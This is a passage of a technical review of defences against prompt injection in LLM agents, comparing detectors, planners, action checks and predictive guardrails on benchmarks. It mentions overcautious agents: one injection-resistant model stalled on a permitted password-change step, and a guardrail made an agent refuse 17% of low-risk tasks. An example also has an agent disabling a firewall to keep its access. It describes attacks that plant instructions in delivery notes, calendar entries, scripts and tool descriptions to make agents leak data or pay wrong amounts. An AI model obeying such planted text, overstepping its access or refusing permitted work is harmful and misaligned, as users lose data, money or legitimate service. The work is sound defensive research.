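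The table gives results for five of the fifteen detectors and for a general language model used as a judge, which also received the user's request. The detection rates use thresholds that flag 1% of harmless texts on the same benchmark, while the last column uses each system's default threshold.

| Detector | Caught in product names | Caught in emails, tables and code | Harmless shop and airline replies flagged |
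|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| Sheltron | 95.2% | 57.2% | 4.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 52.7% | 95.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 78.3% | 8.3% | 5.4% |

Thirteen of the fifteen detectors caught more injections in product names than in open text. One of the two exceptions, PIGuard, was trained on the same kind of input as BIPIA's. The overall pattern fits the hypothesis, but the two benchmarks also use different attacks. Many of BIPIA's injections are only instructions to do a harmless unrelated task or to change the answer, such as by writing it backwards, whereas the shop attacks are instructions to take actions. Putting the same instruction in a product name and in an email would isolate the effect of the field.

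Liu's results suggest that prediction could help avoid false alarms on harmless replies. When an agent changed a password, the tool returned "Password updated.", and the detector PIGuard gave that reply the highest possible injection score, 1.00. A world model would predict almost exactly that message after that call. Such false alarms are common in some detectors. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of clean replies in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Those false alarms would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks.

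Extra context doesn't always help, however. Sheltron can also take the user's request as input, and adding it raised false alarms on the shop and airline replies from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the detector may not have been trained for it.

Agents that work in a terminal encounter even more open-ended text. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in files, file names, settings, archives and terminal output. In one example, a comment in a training script told the agent to upload a private security key. On a subset of cases where attacks often worked, 58.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence and about 44% succeeded with safety classifiers designed for chat. Strengthening the agent's instructions reduced the success rate to 14.3%. A surprise check would also have difficulty in these places, because setup files and scripts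 routinely include instructions to run commands.

### Keeping only the data the agent expects

An expectation can also filter a tool's output instead of triggering an alarm. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) have a language model state, before it reads the output, what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. The model then extracts only the data that match and passes them to the agent.

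In the broken kettle case, the model might expect an order number, a status and a list of items with positive prices. The delivery note isn't needed, so the instruction planted there never reaches the agent. The method needs no surprise score because it discards everything unexpected, suspicious or not.

Extraction can't remove an injection if the agent needs the whole text, for example to summarise an email. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second check, in which they show the reply to a language model and see whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, they treat the reply as potentially malicious, and the model removes the part that triggered the call.

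They tested both steps together on AgentDojo. The attack figures are for the most effective of three attacks, which presents the planted instruction as an important message.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed: no defence | Harmless tasks completed: both steps | Attacks successful: no defence | Attacks successful: both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.86% | 48.45% | 26.45% | 0.53% |
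| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.48% | 28.87% | 22.23% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.51% | 45.36% | 29.82% | 0.11% |

The defence stopped nearly all the attacks, but the Qwen3-32B agent completed little more than half as many harmless tasks with it as without it. Even during attacks, all three agents completed fewer of their users' tasks when the defence was on. The defence also requires at least three extra model calls for each tool reply.

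The second check caused much of the loss with Qwen3-32B, because the model often mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted information that the task needed. With extraction alone, this agent completed 63.92% of harmless tasks, and 72.16% when the extracting model could also see the conversation. Attacks on that version succeeded 0.69% of the time on average, compared with 10.33% for an undefended agent, although these averages include a condition with no attack. With Llama 3.1 70B, however, letting the extracting model see the conversation reduced completion of harmless tasks from 38.14% to 25.77%.

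Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a false value in the right format gets through. If the agent looks up Doctor John's email address and receives the attacker's address instead, the reply still has the expected format.

### Comparing a tool's description with its code

An injection can reach the agent before it calls any tool, because the agent reads the tools' descriptions first. An attacker might add an instruction to the description of `get_order` to save the customer's records to a public folder, while leaving the tool's code unchanged. Song and colleagues check for this by having a language model summarise the code and then decide whether the description contains anything the code does not support.

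The test covered 503 tools, 377 of which had instructions planted in their descriptions. With Qwen3-14B, the method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. It missed 3.5% of the injected descriptions and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. Since most of the tools were malicious, flagging every tool would have been right about 75% of the time.

Their results also show that it helps to have something to compare the text with. When Qwen3-8B read only the descriptions, it flagged every injected one but also 91.3% of the harmless ones. When it could compare them with the code, it missed 7.4% of the injected descriptions but flagged only 9.5% of the harmless ones. The prompts also differed, but the drop in false alarms is large.

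Most of the false alarms with Qwen3-14B came from tools whose simplified benchmark code did less than described. Real tools with outdated documentation could cause the same problem. Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. Phi-4 flagged 31.0% of harmless tools, Mistral 7B missed 56.2% of the injected ones, and Vicuna 7B missed 98.1%.

This check adds less work during a run than parsing every reply, because it runs before the agent uses the tool and needs repeating only when the tool changes. But it requires the source code, which the operator of a remote service may not share. A harmful tool with an accurate description would also pass. The 93.8% figure applies to descriptions and is little evidence about injections in a tool's replies, because the code of `get_order` can work exactly as described and still return a poisoned delivery note.

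### Honest replies also contain instructions

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in a tool's reply, and all these defences have to deal with that. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a service that asks for a code it has just sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores the request can't finish the password change its user asked for. They observed this failure in models trained to resist injection. One such model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had permission to retrieve it and had been told to complete the task alone.

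Legitimate instructions in a tool's output create two problems for a surprise check. An unfamiliar one may raise a false alarm. And a world model that has learned to predict instructions from a service may assign less surprise to an attacker's instruction.

Prediction can partly distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones, because many legitimate instructions are predictable from the tool call. For example, a request for a confirmation code is likely after a password change and unlikely after an order lookup. Prediction doesn't help when a service introduces a new step, and an attacker who knows the routine could word an injection as a confirmation step.

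Another approach is to compare the instruction with the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that gives a language model the user's task and has it remove only planted requests unrelated to that task. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to distinguish replies with conflicting instructions, replies with helpful instructions and replies with no instructions. For example, a grammar tool's recommendation to use the active voice is a helpful instruction when the user has asked to improve an essay.

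Jia and colleagues' classifier uses the model's attention, which measures how strongly each word in the reply draws on each word in the user's request. Conflicting instructions tend to have weaker links to the request. The classifier detected them better with three categories than with two (conflicting instructions and everything else). However, GPT-4o wrote the test cases, and real attackers may disguise their instructions more carefully. In the Gemini study, an earlier, simpler attention-based detector caught 87% of Beam Search attacks and 69% of Actor Critic attacks against a small open model, but with a false-alarm rate of up to 10%.

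Dhouib and colleagues respond by training the agent itself. A frozen copy of the model first invents tasks that require following legitimate guidance from a tool, solves them, and writes injections for some of the replies. A second copy then learns to continue as the frozen copy did without the injection:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the frozen copy's next-token distribution after reading the clean text, and $p_\theta$ is the next-token distribution of the copy in training. That copy reads $h'_i$, which is either the clean text or the version with the injection. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. The training leaves the tool's legitimate guidance in place, so the model learns to ignore the injection while still using the rest of the tool's output.

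With Google's Gemma model on AgentDojo, this training reduced attack success from 39.5% to 1.0% and raised the share of users' tasks completed during attacks from 64.0% to 80.5%. Completion of harmless tasks fell by one point, compared with seven points for SecAlign++, an earlier training method that resisted attacks equally well. The attacks were not tailored to the trained model. The method also raises no alarm, so an operator might never learn that someone had tampered with a page.

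A monitor can also use surprise to decide which tool replies to check more closely. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* describes systems in which a fast filter screens every tool reply and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the conversation. Anthropic uses probes this way in many of its products. A surprise score could serve as the fast filter, and a legitimate but unexpected instruction would then cause a short delay instead of a failed task. More false alarms would therefore be acceptable than with a monitor that stops the agent, but any injection with a low surprise score would skip the second check.

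## Is an unexpected action easier to detect than an unexpected tool output?

An unexpected action seems easier to detect than an unexpected tool output when a prompt injection sends an agent off its task. A user's request usually implies a short list of sensible actions, while a tool's reply can contain almost anything, so a monitor that checks the agent's next call has less to predict than one that checks the reply. It loses this advantage when an attacker plants false data instead of instructions, because the harmful action can then look normal.

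### PlanGuard: a plan made without outside content

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, take the expectation from a separate language model, the planner, which never receives anything a tool returns. From the user's instruction $I$ and the tool definitions $\mathcal{T}$ alone, it lists the calls the task should need:

$$S_{\text{ref}} = P(I, \mathcal{T})$$

Ordinary software then compares each call the agent proposes with this list. It allows calls that match exactly and blocks calls to unlisted tools. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, another language model reads the instruction, the list, the call and the agent's stated reasoning, and decides whether the difference matters. This second stage is necessary because two models rarely write arguments identically; the planner may write "last_week" and the agent "lastweek".

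In the kettle case, the planner would predict a call to `get_order` on 4417 and then one to `issue_refund`. The planted delivery note might still cause the agent to try to email the customer's address to a stranger. But the planner never receives the note, so its list contains no email and the software blocks the call.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 injection cases. They told the agent, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2, to execute any command in a tool's reply, because the model's own safety training would otherwise have stopped some attacks. Without PlanGuard, 72.8% of attacks succeeded, and with it, none did. PlanGuard's first stage alone also stopped every attack, but its false-alarm rate was 27% on one part of the benchmark and 38% on the other. Adding the second stage reduced the overall false-alarm rate to 1.49%.

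Gong and Deng attribute the perfect score to the design, since a planner that never reads the injection can't list the attacker's tool. They don't report how many tasks the agent completed or how much the extra model calls cost. They also argue that an attacker who knew the design would struggle to get past it, but they don't test this. They acknowledge the main gap, which is that for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not its amount or recipient. Similarly, it can predict a refund for the kettle but not that the right amount is $38.

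### AttriGuard: the same step with weaker outside text

A plan made in advance is also a poor guide when the right next step depends on what a tool returns. *AttriGuard* therefore forms a new expectation at every step:

1. The agent reads the full history and proposes its next calls.
2. A language model rewrites the tools' replies to make them less commanding. It turns structured data into prose and commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" turns into a note that the text asks for a report to be sent.
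3. The same agent proposes its next calls again, with its past actions unchanged but the rewritten replies in place of the originals.
4. Software looks for each original call among the new ones. If the tool is missing, it blocks the call. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call fits the user's task.

The test approximates a quantity called the control effect. For a proposed call $c$ at step $t$,

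$$\text{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original replies, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability if those replies could inform the agent but not steer it. This is a difference between two surprisals, much like the score Xu and colleagues calculated for tool replies, but here it measures the surprise of an action. If the delivery note raised the probability of an email from 0.01 to 0.90, the control effect would be 4.5 nats. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call reappears.

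On AgentDojo, the average success rate of four standard attacks fell from 16.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to zero with Llama 3.3 70B. The Gemini agent completed more harmless tasks (67.4%, up from 57.6%), while the Llama agent completed fewer (54.4%, down from 59.8%). Runs took about three times as long, and the Llama agent used about twice as many tokens. The largest loss was on travel tasks, where the Llama agent completed roughly 20% fewer. Travel tasks can take up to 18 calls, and every call is another chance for the two versions to differ for harmless reasons.

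Letting the agent act on the rewritten replies and skipping the comparison would take less computation. With GPT-4.1 mini, this also stopped every attack, but completion of harmless tasks dropped from 70.6% to 61.8% because the rewriting loses details. Tool-result parsing, the method of Yu and colleagues, has a similar drawback. AttriGuard lets the agent work from the original replies and uses the rewritten ones only for the comparison.

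The AttriGuard paper also tests the defence against attackers who knew how it worked and could try 200 versions of each injection. Across 61 cases, these attackers succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. The best of the other defences tested let through 29.5% and 24.6%, respectively. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. Such a visit can look like part of the user's research, so the agent proposed it even without a command.

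### AgentSentry: finding the moment of takeover

AgentSentry, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, runs after each tool return and before the agent's next action. It saves the state of the run and compares what the agent would do in four situations, without executing any of the calls:

| | Original reply | Reply with suspect passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| With the user's request | The action the agent is about to take | Does the agent still propose that action? |
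| With a fixed probe instead of the request | The action the reply would cause by itself | Does that action disappear? |

The probe tells the model to report whether the reply tries to control the agent, quote the passages that do so, and name the action they would lead to. Software then deletes the quoted passages to create the cleaned reply. The main score is

$$S^L = \hat{p}_{\text{original}}(a) - \hat{p}_{\text{cleaned}}(a)$$

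where $a$ is the pending action and each $\hat{p}$ is the share of reruns, with the user's request in place, that propose exactly the same tool and arguments. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once, so the score was either 0 or 1 for any action the agent was about to take. An alarm sounds if the pending action disappears after cleaning and the action named by the probe disappears too.

In the poisoned kettle order, the agent might be about to send the email. If the planted sentence were removed, it would propose the refund instead. The probe would also point to the email, and the two results together would trigger the alarm.

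AgentSentry has two further rules for slower attacks. It raises an alarm if dependence on outside content grows over three successive replies, or if it detects a consequential action that the probe linked to an earlier reply. After an alarm, AgentSentry removes the passage and lets the agent choose again. In one set of attacks, agents completed 92.3% of users' tasks this way, compared with 55.4% when an alarm ended the run.

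An action check can miss an injected instruction until the agent starts to follow it. In one recorded run, a calendar entry contained an instruction for the agent to read the user's unread email, forward it to an attacker and delete the evidence. The probe exposed this instruction at the first tool return, but the agent's next two actions, looking up a contact and creating a lunch event, were both part of the user's request. AgentSentry raised no alarm until the agent proposed reading the email.

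With the defence, none of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against any of the three models tested. Without it, attacks succeeded on average 26.2% of the time against GPT-4o, 38.9% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 33.2% against Qwen3-Max. The completion rate for harmless tasks fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5 for Qwen3-Max, and rose by 3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Qwen3-Max, the defence increased the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

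In harder tests with 96 longer workflows, 11 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless workflows. Two of 19 working attacks designed around its mechanism also got through. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so the probe found no instruction to remove.

### Scoring the whole run

The three defences above check one call at a time. A run can also go wrong when each step looks reasonable, such as when the agent repeats a finished job. Two recent detectors check the full sequence of steps for such failures.

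In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to read an agent's reasoning, actions and observations. To build a training and test set of 63,484 runs, they took correct runs, had a language model introduce a fault into a copy of each, and completed the copy from there. The faults cover failed tasks, wasted steps, and agents that carry on when they should stop.

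TrajAD reached an F1 score of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty runs detected. TrajAD also identified the exact faulty step and roughly described the fault in 53.75% of cases, while no untrained model did both in more than 9.1%. Knowing the faulty step could let an agent return to the step before it instead of starting again. On simulated physical tasks that Liu and colleagues left out of training, TrajAD detected faults about as well (83.1%), but only 38.3% of the locations it gave were correct.

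*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a much smaller network that reads only the task and the list of actions. The network is trained to match plans to tasks, and also to compress and reconstruct normal sequences of actions, so a badly ordered sequence produces a large reconstruction error. This error is one measure of how unexpected the actions are. Combining task matching and reconstruction gave an F1 of 0.92 on validation data, compared with 0.82 for task matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone.

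Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 and 0.94 on two test sets in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps into good plans. In one example, GPT-5 added a search for new apps to a plan for changing a customer's phone services. Each check took 32 milliseconds, compared with 557 or more for the language-model judges Advani tested through an online service. The precision figures imply that Trajectory Guard flagged roughly 5% of normal runs. It also caught 86% and 92% of the bad runs in two outside collections, but its false-alarm rate there can't be measured because neither collection contained normal runs. Accuracy fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more.

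About half the runs in the synthetic tests were faulty. In ordinary use, where faults are rarer, a larger share of alarms would be false. Trajectory Guard also doesn't process tool outputs, so it can't detect a false output unless the agent's actions become strange.

### Content checks and action checks on the same attacks

The AgentSentry experiments allow a direct comparison, because Zhang and colleagues ran many defences on the same AgentDojo tasks. These are the results with GPT-4o:

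| Defence | What it examines | Attacks successful | Harmless tasks interrupted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 26.2% | 0% | 78.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | The text of the reply | 9.8% | 65.0% | 41.2% |
| Task Shield | Whether the action fits the task | 4.9% | 22.7% | 71.1% |
| AttriGuard | Whether the action survives weaker text | 4.2% | 25.8% | 73.2% |
| AgentSentry | Whether the action survives cleaned text | 0% | 2.1% | 76.3% |

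All three action checks stopped more attacks than the text classifier, ProtectAI v2, and interrupted far fewer harmless tasks. However, ProtectAI v2 recognises text that resembles known attacks and doesn't predict what the tool should return, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well a check for unexpected tool outputs would perform.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues isolated the benefit of looking at the action by changing AgentSentry to clean every reply the probe flagged as suspicious, whatever the agent was about to do. About as many attacks got through as before, but the system intervened in 21 of 36 harmless runs instead of 6. An unusual but harmless reply doesn't trigger an action check if the agent's next call stays the same.

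AttriGuard did worse here than in its own paper. The two tests used different models, and AttriGuard's developers had excluded 62 of 944 attack cases from theirs, including those where the user had left the decision to outside content. The team behind a competing system ran the retest, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### When the harmful action is the expected one

Most attacks in these benchmarks try to give the agent a new task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts the task already under way. In one, a buyer in a dispute submits evidence that a refund should be $1,074.99, while the amount authorised in the platform's order record is $899.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so only the amount is wrong.

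The tests covered five models and seven defences, but not PlanGuard, AttriGuard or AgentSentry. Without a defence, 17.0% of attacks succeeded. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes from the user's request, reduced this only to 15.4%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. DRIFT can screen tool outputs for instructions that conflict with the request, and can also check calls against a plan. With screening alone, 6.6% of attacks succeeded. With the plan check added, 7.0% succeeded, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 98.0% to 88.9%.

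A closer analysis of two models shows why the plans and rules helped so little. Progent and the full version of DRIFT together blocked 11 of the agents' 173 harmful calls, all through checks on arguments. Checks on the choice of tool blocked none, because the agents had chosen the right tool.

Screening the reply also worked less well against false facts. It cut the success rate of direct instructions, such as "Issue a refund of $1,074.99", from 15.0% to 2.4%. When the attacker presented the same figure as a fact, as in "The authorized refund total is $1,074.99", the success rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%.

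Suppose an attacker changes the account number on a courier's monthly invoice before the shop's assistant pays it. PlanGuard's planner would expect a payment but have no account number to check it against. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve facts, so the second version of the agent would probably pay the same false account. AgentSentry would find no instruction to delete. The AttriGuard paper acknowledges that tracing what caused an action can't establish whether the data behind it are genuine.

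A surprise check would do no better with only this invoice, since every account number is about equally improbable. It needs independent evidence of the right one, such as last month's invoice or a verified supplier list. In Xu and colleagues' retail experiment, false payment identifiers likewise raised surprise consistently only when the true one had appeared earlier. Even with such evidence, the courier may really have changed banks, so it is sensible to confirm the number before paying.

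The two kinds of check therefore fail on different cases:

| What happens in the shop | Action check | Surprise check |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery note tells the assistant to email a stranger | Likely to catch the email | Uncertain, because notes vary so much |
| The shop renames a field in its order records | No alarm if the next call is normal | Possible false alarm |
| The kettle's price changes between two readings | Likely to miss it, because a refund is expected | Can catch it from the first reading |
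| A delivered order is marked lost before the first reading | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it without another source |
| The assistant misreads a correct record and refunds the mug | May catch it | Nothing wrong with the reply to detect |

### Attempts to use both kinds of evidence

Dubey's monitor comes closest to a combination. It keeps separate running scores for each step's text (which includes the tool's results), the agent's uncertainty and its action. It raises an alarm based on the highest score, so averaging doesn't weaken a strong signal in one of them.

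The monitor detected strange behaviour more reliably than bad content. Across nine collections of agent runs, it caught 48 to 100% of loops in the collections that contained them, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document and 5 to 50% of cases with malformed data. On ATBench, a public collection, it detected 50.8% of runs in which the agent exceeded its permissions but 3.8% of runs involving inaccurate information.

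Dubey then added nine measurements of the tool's output, such as how closely it resembled the query. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% of 313 runs, and detection of behavioural failures rose from 74% to 79% of 561. Monitoring outputs as well as actions can therefore catch more corrupted content without missing more behavioural failures. But the monitor predicts numerical summaries of an output rather than its actual contents, and the faults came from a testing program rather than an attacker trying to avoid detection.

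VISTA-Guard also uses both kinds of evidence, but without a world model to predict the replies. No published study seems to have compared a language world model's predictions, an action check, and a combination of the two on the same attacks. The 90 cases from Zhang, Bertran and colleagues would suit this test because each specifies a trustworthy record or procedure that settles the disputed decision. A monitor could base its prediction on that source and compare the prediction with what the attacker wrote.

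## Does predicting consequences before an action make agents safer?

Predicting consequences makes agents safer only in some settings, and a high safety score doesn't mean the predictions were right. Predictive guardrails can stop a bad refund before the money is sent, and their developers report large reductions in harm. A later study that varied the forecast and its power to block actions found less consistent gains, at several times the cost.

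### How SafePred turns a forecast into a decision

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its windows and menus. The paper focuses mainly on delayed harm. In its example, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get one project running. The project works, but system services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

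Before a task starts, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies and merges duplicates. The list also includes a general policy that every action should serve the user's goal. The agent then writes a plan, and SafePred repeats the following steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model, which is another language model, receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the policies, up to seven recent steps and the current plan.
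3. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, obstruct it or cause something hard to undo.
4. It lists the policies the action would violate, $V_t$, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score, $r_t = \phi(V_t)$.
5. If $r_t$ is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, the action runs. Otherwise the world model explains the problem and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

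The long-term forecast is a general judgement and doesn't simulate each later step. Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable because pages change and an attacker can intervene at any point.

Suppose the kettle shop's assistant is about to refund $380 instead of $38. The short-term forecast would be a confirmation for $380, and the long-term forecast would be an overpayment that is hard to recover. A policy against refunding more than the customer paid would then stop the call.

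One of the paper's sample outputs suggests that the risk score doesn't always depend on the screen forecast. Text planted in a code editor contained an instruction to stop work, and the agent proposed ending the task as failed. The world model predicted no change on the screen but still gave the action a risk score of 0.8, because the agent would be obeying the planted text and abandoning the user's task. A check of the action alone could have produced the same result without any prediction.

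### SafePred's results and a less favourable retest

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks with an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OS-Harm covers prompt injections and the agent's own harmful mistakes. WASP plants instructions on code-hosting and forum pages. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies and the percentage it completed.

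| Protection | OS-Harm: policies followed | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: policies followed | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| Policies in the prompt | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

The paper's headline figure of "over 97.6%" safety refers to these compliance rates, which a language model judged. The fairest comparison is with HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against policies and gives the agent feedback but doesn't predict their consequences. On WASP, SafePred's compliance rate is 4.7 percentage points higher than HarmonyGuard's, a difference of four tasks out of 84. Its completion rate is 21.4 points higher, so the advice and revised plans may have helped the agent more than the extra blocking did.

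The evidence on delayed harm is weaker than the totals suggest. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The unprotected agent followed the policies in 41 of them and SafePred's agent in all 44. An agent given a general safety prompt also followed them in all 44, but it completed only one of the tasks. The paper reports that SafePred's agent completed 35% of these tasks, the same as its rate for all tasks. But the agent's results on the other tasks imply that it completed 11 of the 44 (25%), compared with 10 for the unprotected agent.

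In another test, several guardrails labelled individual steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a general safety classifier, 89.4%. The classifier flagged 2.5% of safe steps as unsafe, and SafePred 4.5%. Forecasting improved the safety judgement only slightly. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used and roughly tripled the running time, though HarmonyGuard was just as slow.

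SafePred did much worse when a competing team tested it on other benchmarks. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how many unsafe runs each guardrail flagged. On SafetyDrift, where risk builds up over several steps, SafePred caught 37.0% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 44.4% of safe ones. On three other benchmarks it caught between 14.7% and 37.5% of unsafe runs. These tests mostly involved tool calls instead of screens and measured detection instead of the agent's final behaviour, so they don't directly contradict the original results. But they suggest those results may not carry over to other kinds of agent.

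### Faster forecasts, trained forecasts and fewer tools

DreamGuard, Lin and colleagues' own system, uses a small network to make forecasts in numbers rather than words. The network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and predicts how the proposed action will change it. DreamGuard uses that prediction to estimate the risk that the action will cause immediate harm and the risk that the run is heading towards harm. It calibrates its thresholds on the highest score in each safe run, as Dubey's monitor does. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

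DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones, but it had trained on other runs from that benchmark. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and flagged 29.4% of safe ones. Predicting the next state helped this system separate safe actions from unsafe ones. On another benchmark, scoring the current state instead raised false alarms from 9.8% to 25.4%, while detection stayed about the same.

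Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a single model both to forecast a run and to judge its safety. The model, VANGUARD, first writes a summary of what is likely to happen next, then reads that summary when making its judgement. During training, a forecast earns the reward

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Sim}(\hat{f}, f) + \lambda u$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the predicted summary, $f$ is a summary of how the run actually continued, and $u$ measures how well the model judges safety after reading $\hat{f}$. The best balance was $\lambda = 0.5$. When training rewarded only similarity to the real continuation, completion of harmless AgentDojo tasks dropped from 68.0% to 35.1%. An accurate summary can evidently leave out what a safety judgement needs.

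VANGUARD reduced the average rate of successful attacks and other unsafe behaviour across four benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%. Tests on three of these benchmarks provide the best evidence that a forecast's content can matter. The rate on those three was 7.2% with VANGUARD's own forecasts, 12.3% when the model had to judge without one, and 5.2% when it received a summary of what would actually happen. Part of the difference between 7.2% and 12.3% may arise because the model lost an input it had learned to use, but a version trained without forecasting did no better, at 14.9%.

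*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for phone agents, which can buy something or delete data with one tap. The guardrail rejects openly harmful requests at the start, then describes the screen each proposed tap would produce and labels the tap safe or unsafe. The paper's combined scores imply that an agent running on Qwen3-VL completed 43% of high-risk tasks without SeerGuard and 13% with it. With SeerGuard, the agent also completed fewer low-risk tasks, 34% instead of 42%, and began refusing 17% of them.

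*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) places the guardrail on the server that provides the agent's tools. The guardrail predicts the state after each call and blocks the call if that state would be unsafe. If the state would be safe but would give the agent dangerous options, the guardrail lets the call run and removes the relevant tools from the agent's next list. For example, an agent with administrator rights might switch off a firewall to keep its access to a system. If the tool for switching off the firewall is removed, the agent has to open the specific ports it needs instead. It can then continue its work without the interruption a blocked call would cause.

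### With advice, with enforcement and with neither

All these results measure the whole system, so they can't establish how much of the improvement comes from the forecast. To investigate this, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements:

- *No prediction*: the agent acts on its own judgement.
- *Advisory prediction*: the agent can ask a world model about an action but is free to ignore the answer.
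- *Enforced prediction*: the world model checks each eligible action, and software blocks those it considers too risky until the agent proposes an acceptable alternative.

The forecasts followed SafePred's method, and the same language model normally served as both agent and world model. HarnessAudit tests agents on digital workflows with rules about which tools, records and information they may use. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls with the number and severity of violations. IS-Bench tests agents on household tasks in a simulator, and the table shows the percentage of tasks they completed with every safety check confirmed.

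| Model | Digital safety: none | Advisory | Enforced | Household safe success: none | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Enforced prediction raised the digital safety score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Task completion barely changed for Gemini and Qwen but fell by 4.7 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 8.4 for GLM. In the household tasks, enforcement clearly helped only Gemini. Advisory prediction had no consistent benefit in either setting.

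Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured the Qwen agent without predictions three times, as a baseline for different experiments, and its digital safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. GPT-5.6 Terra's household result fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when forecasts became available. The model never requested a forecast, so the forecasts can't have caused the drop, although the changed prompt might have.

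The trade-off remained with different world models. With Qwen as the agent, forecasts from Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Flash raised digital safety by 2.7 and 3.7 points when enforced, and lowered it by 5.9 and 4.8 points when advisory. Enforcement again reduced task completion slightly.

Prediction also increased token use. A digital task took an average of about 135,000 tokens without prediction, 288,000 with advisory prediction and 850,000 with enforcement, or 6.3 times the original amount. Household tasks took 3.15 times as many tokens with enforcement. The extra tokens come from the forecasts, the history and policies sent again with each one, and the agent's revised proposals.

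### Risky cases are the ones the forecasts miss

To test the forecasts separately, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded runs, each with a proposed action. The models predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. They predicted as far ahead as the sixth action in digital workflows and the third in household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

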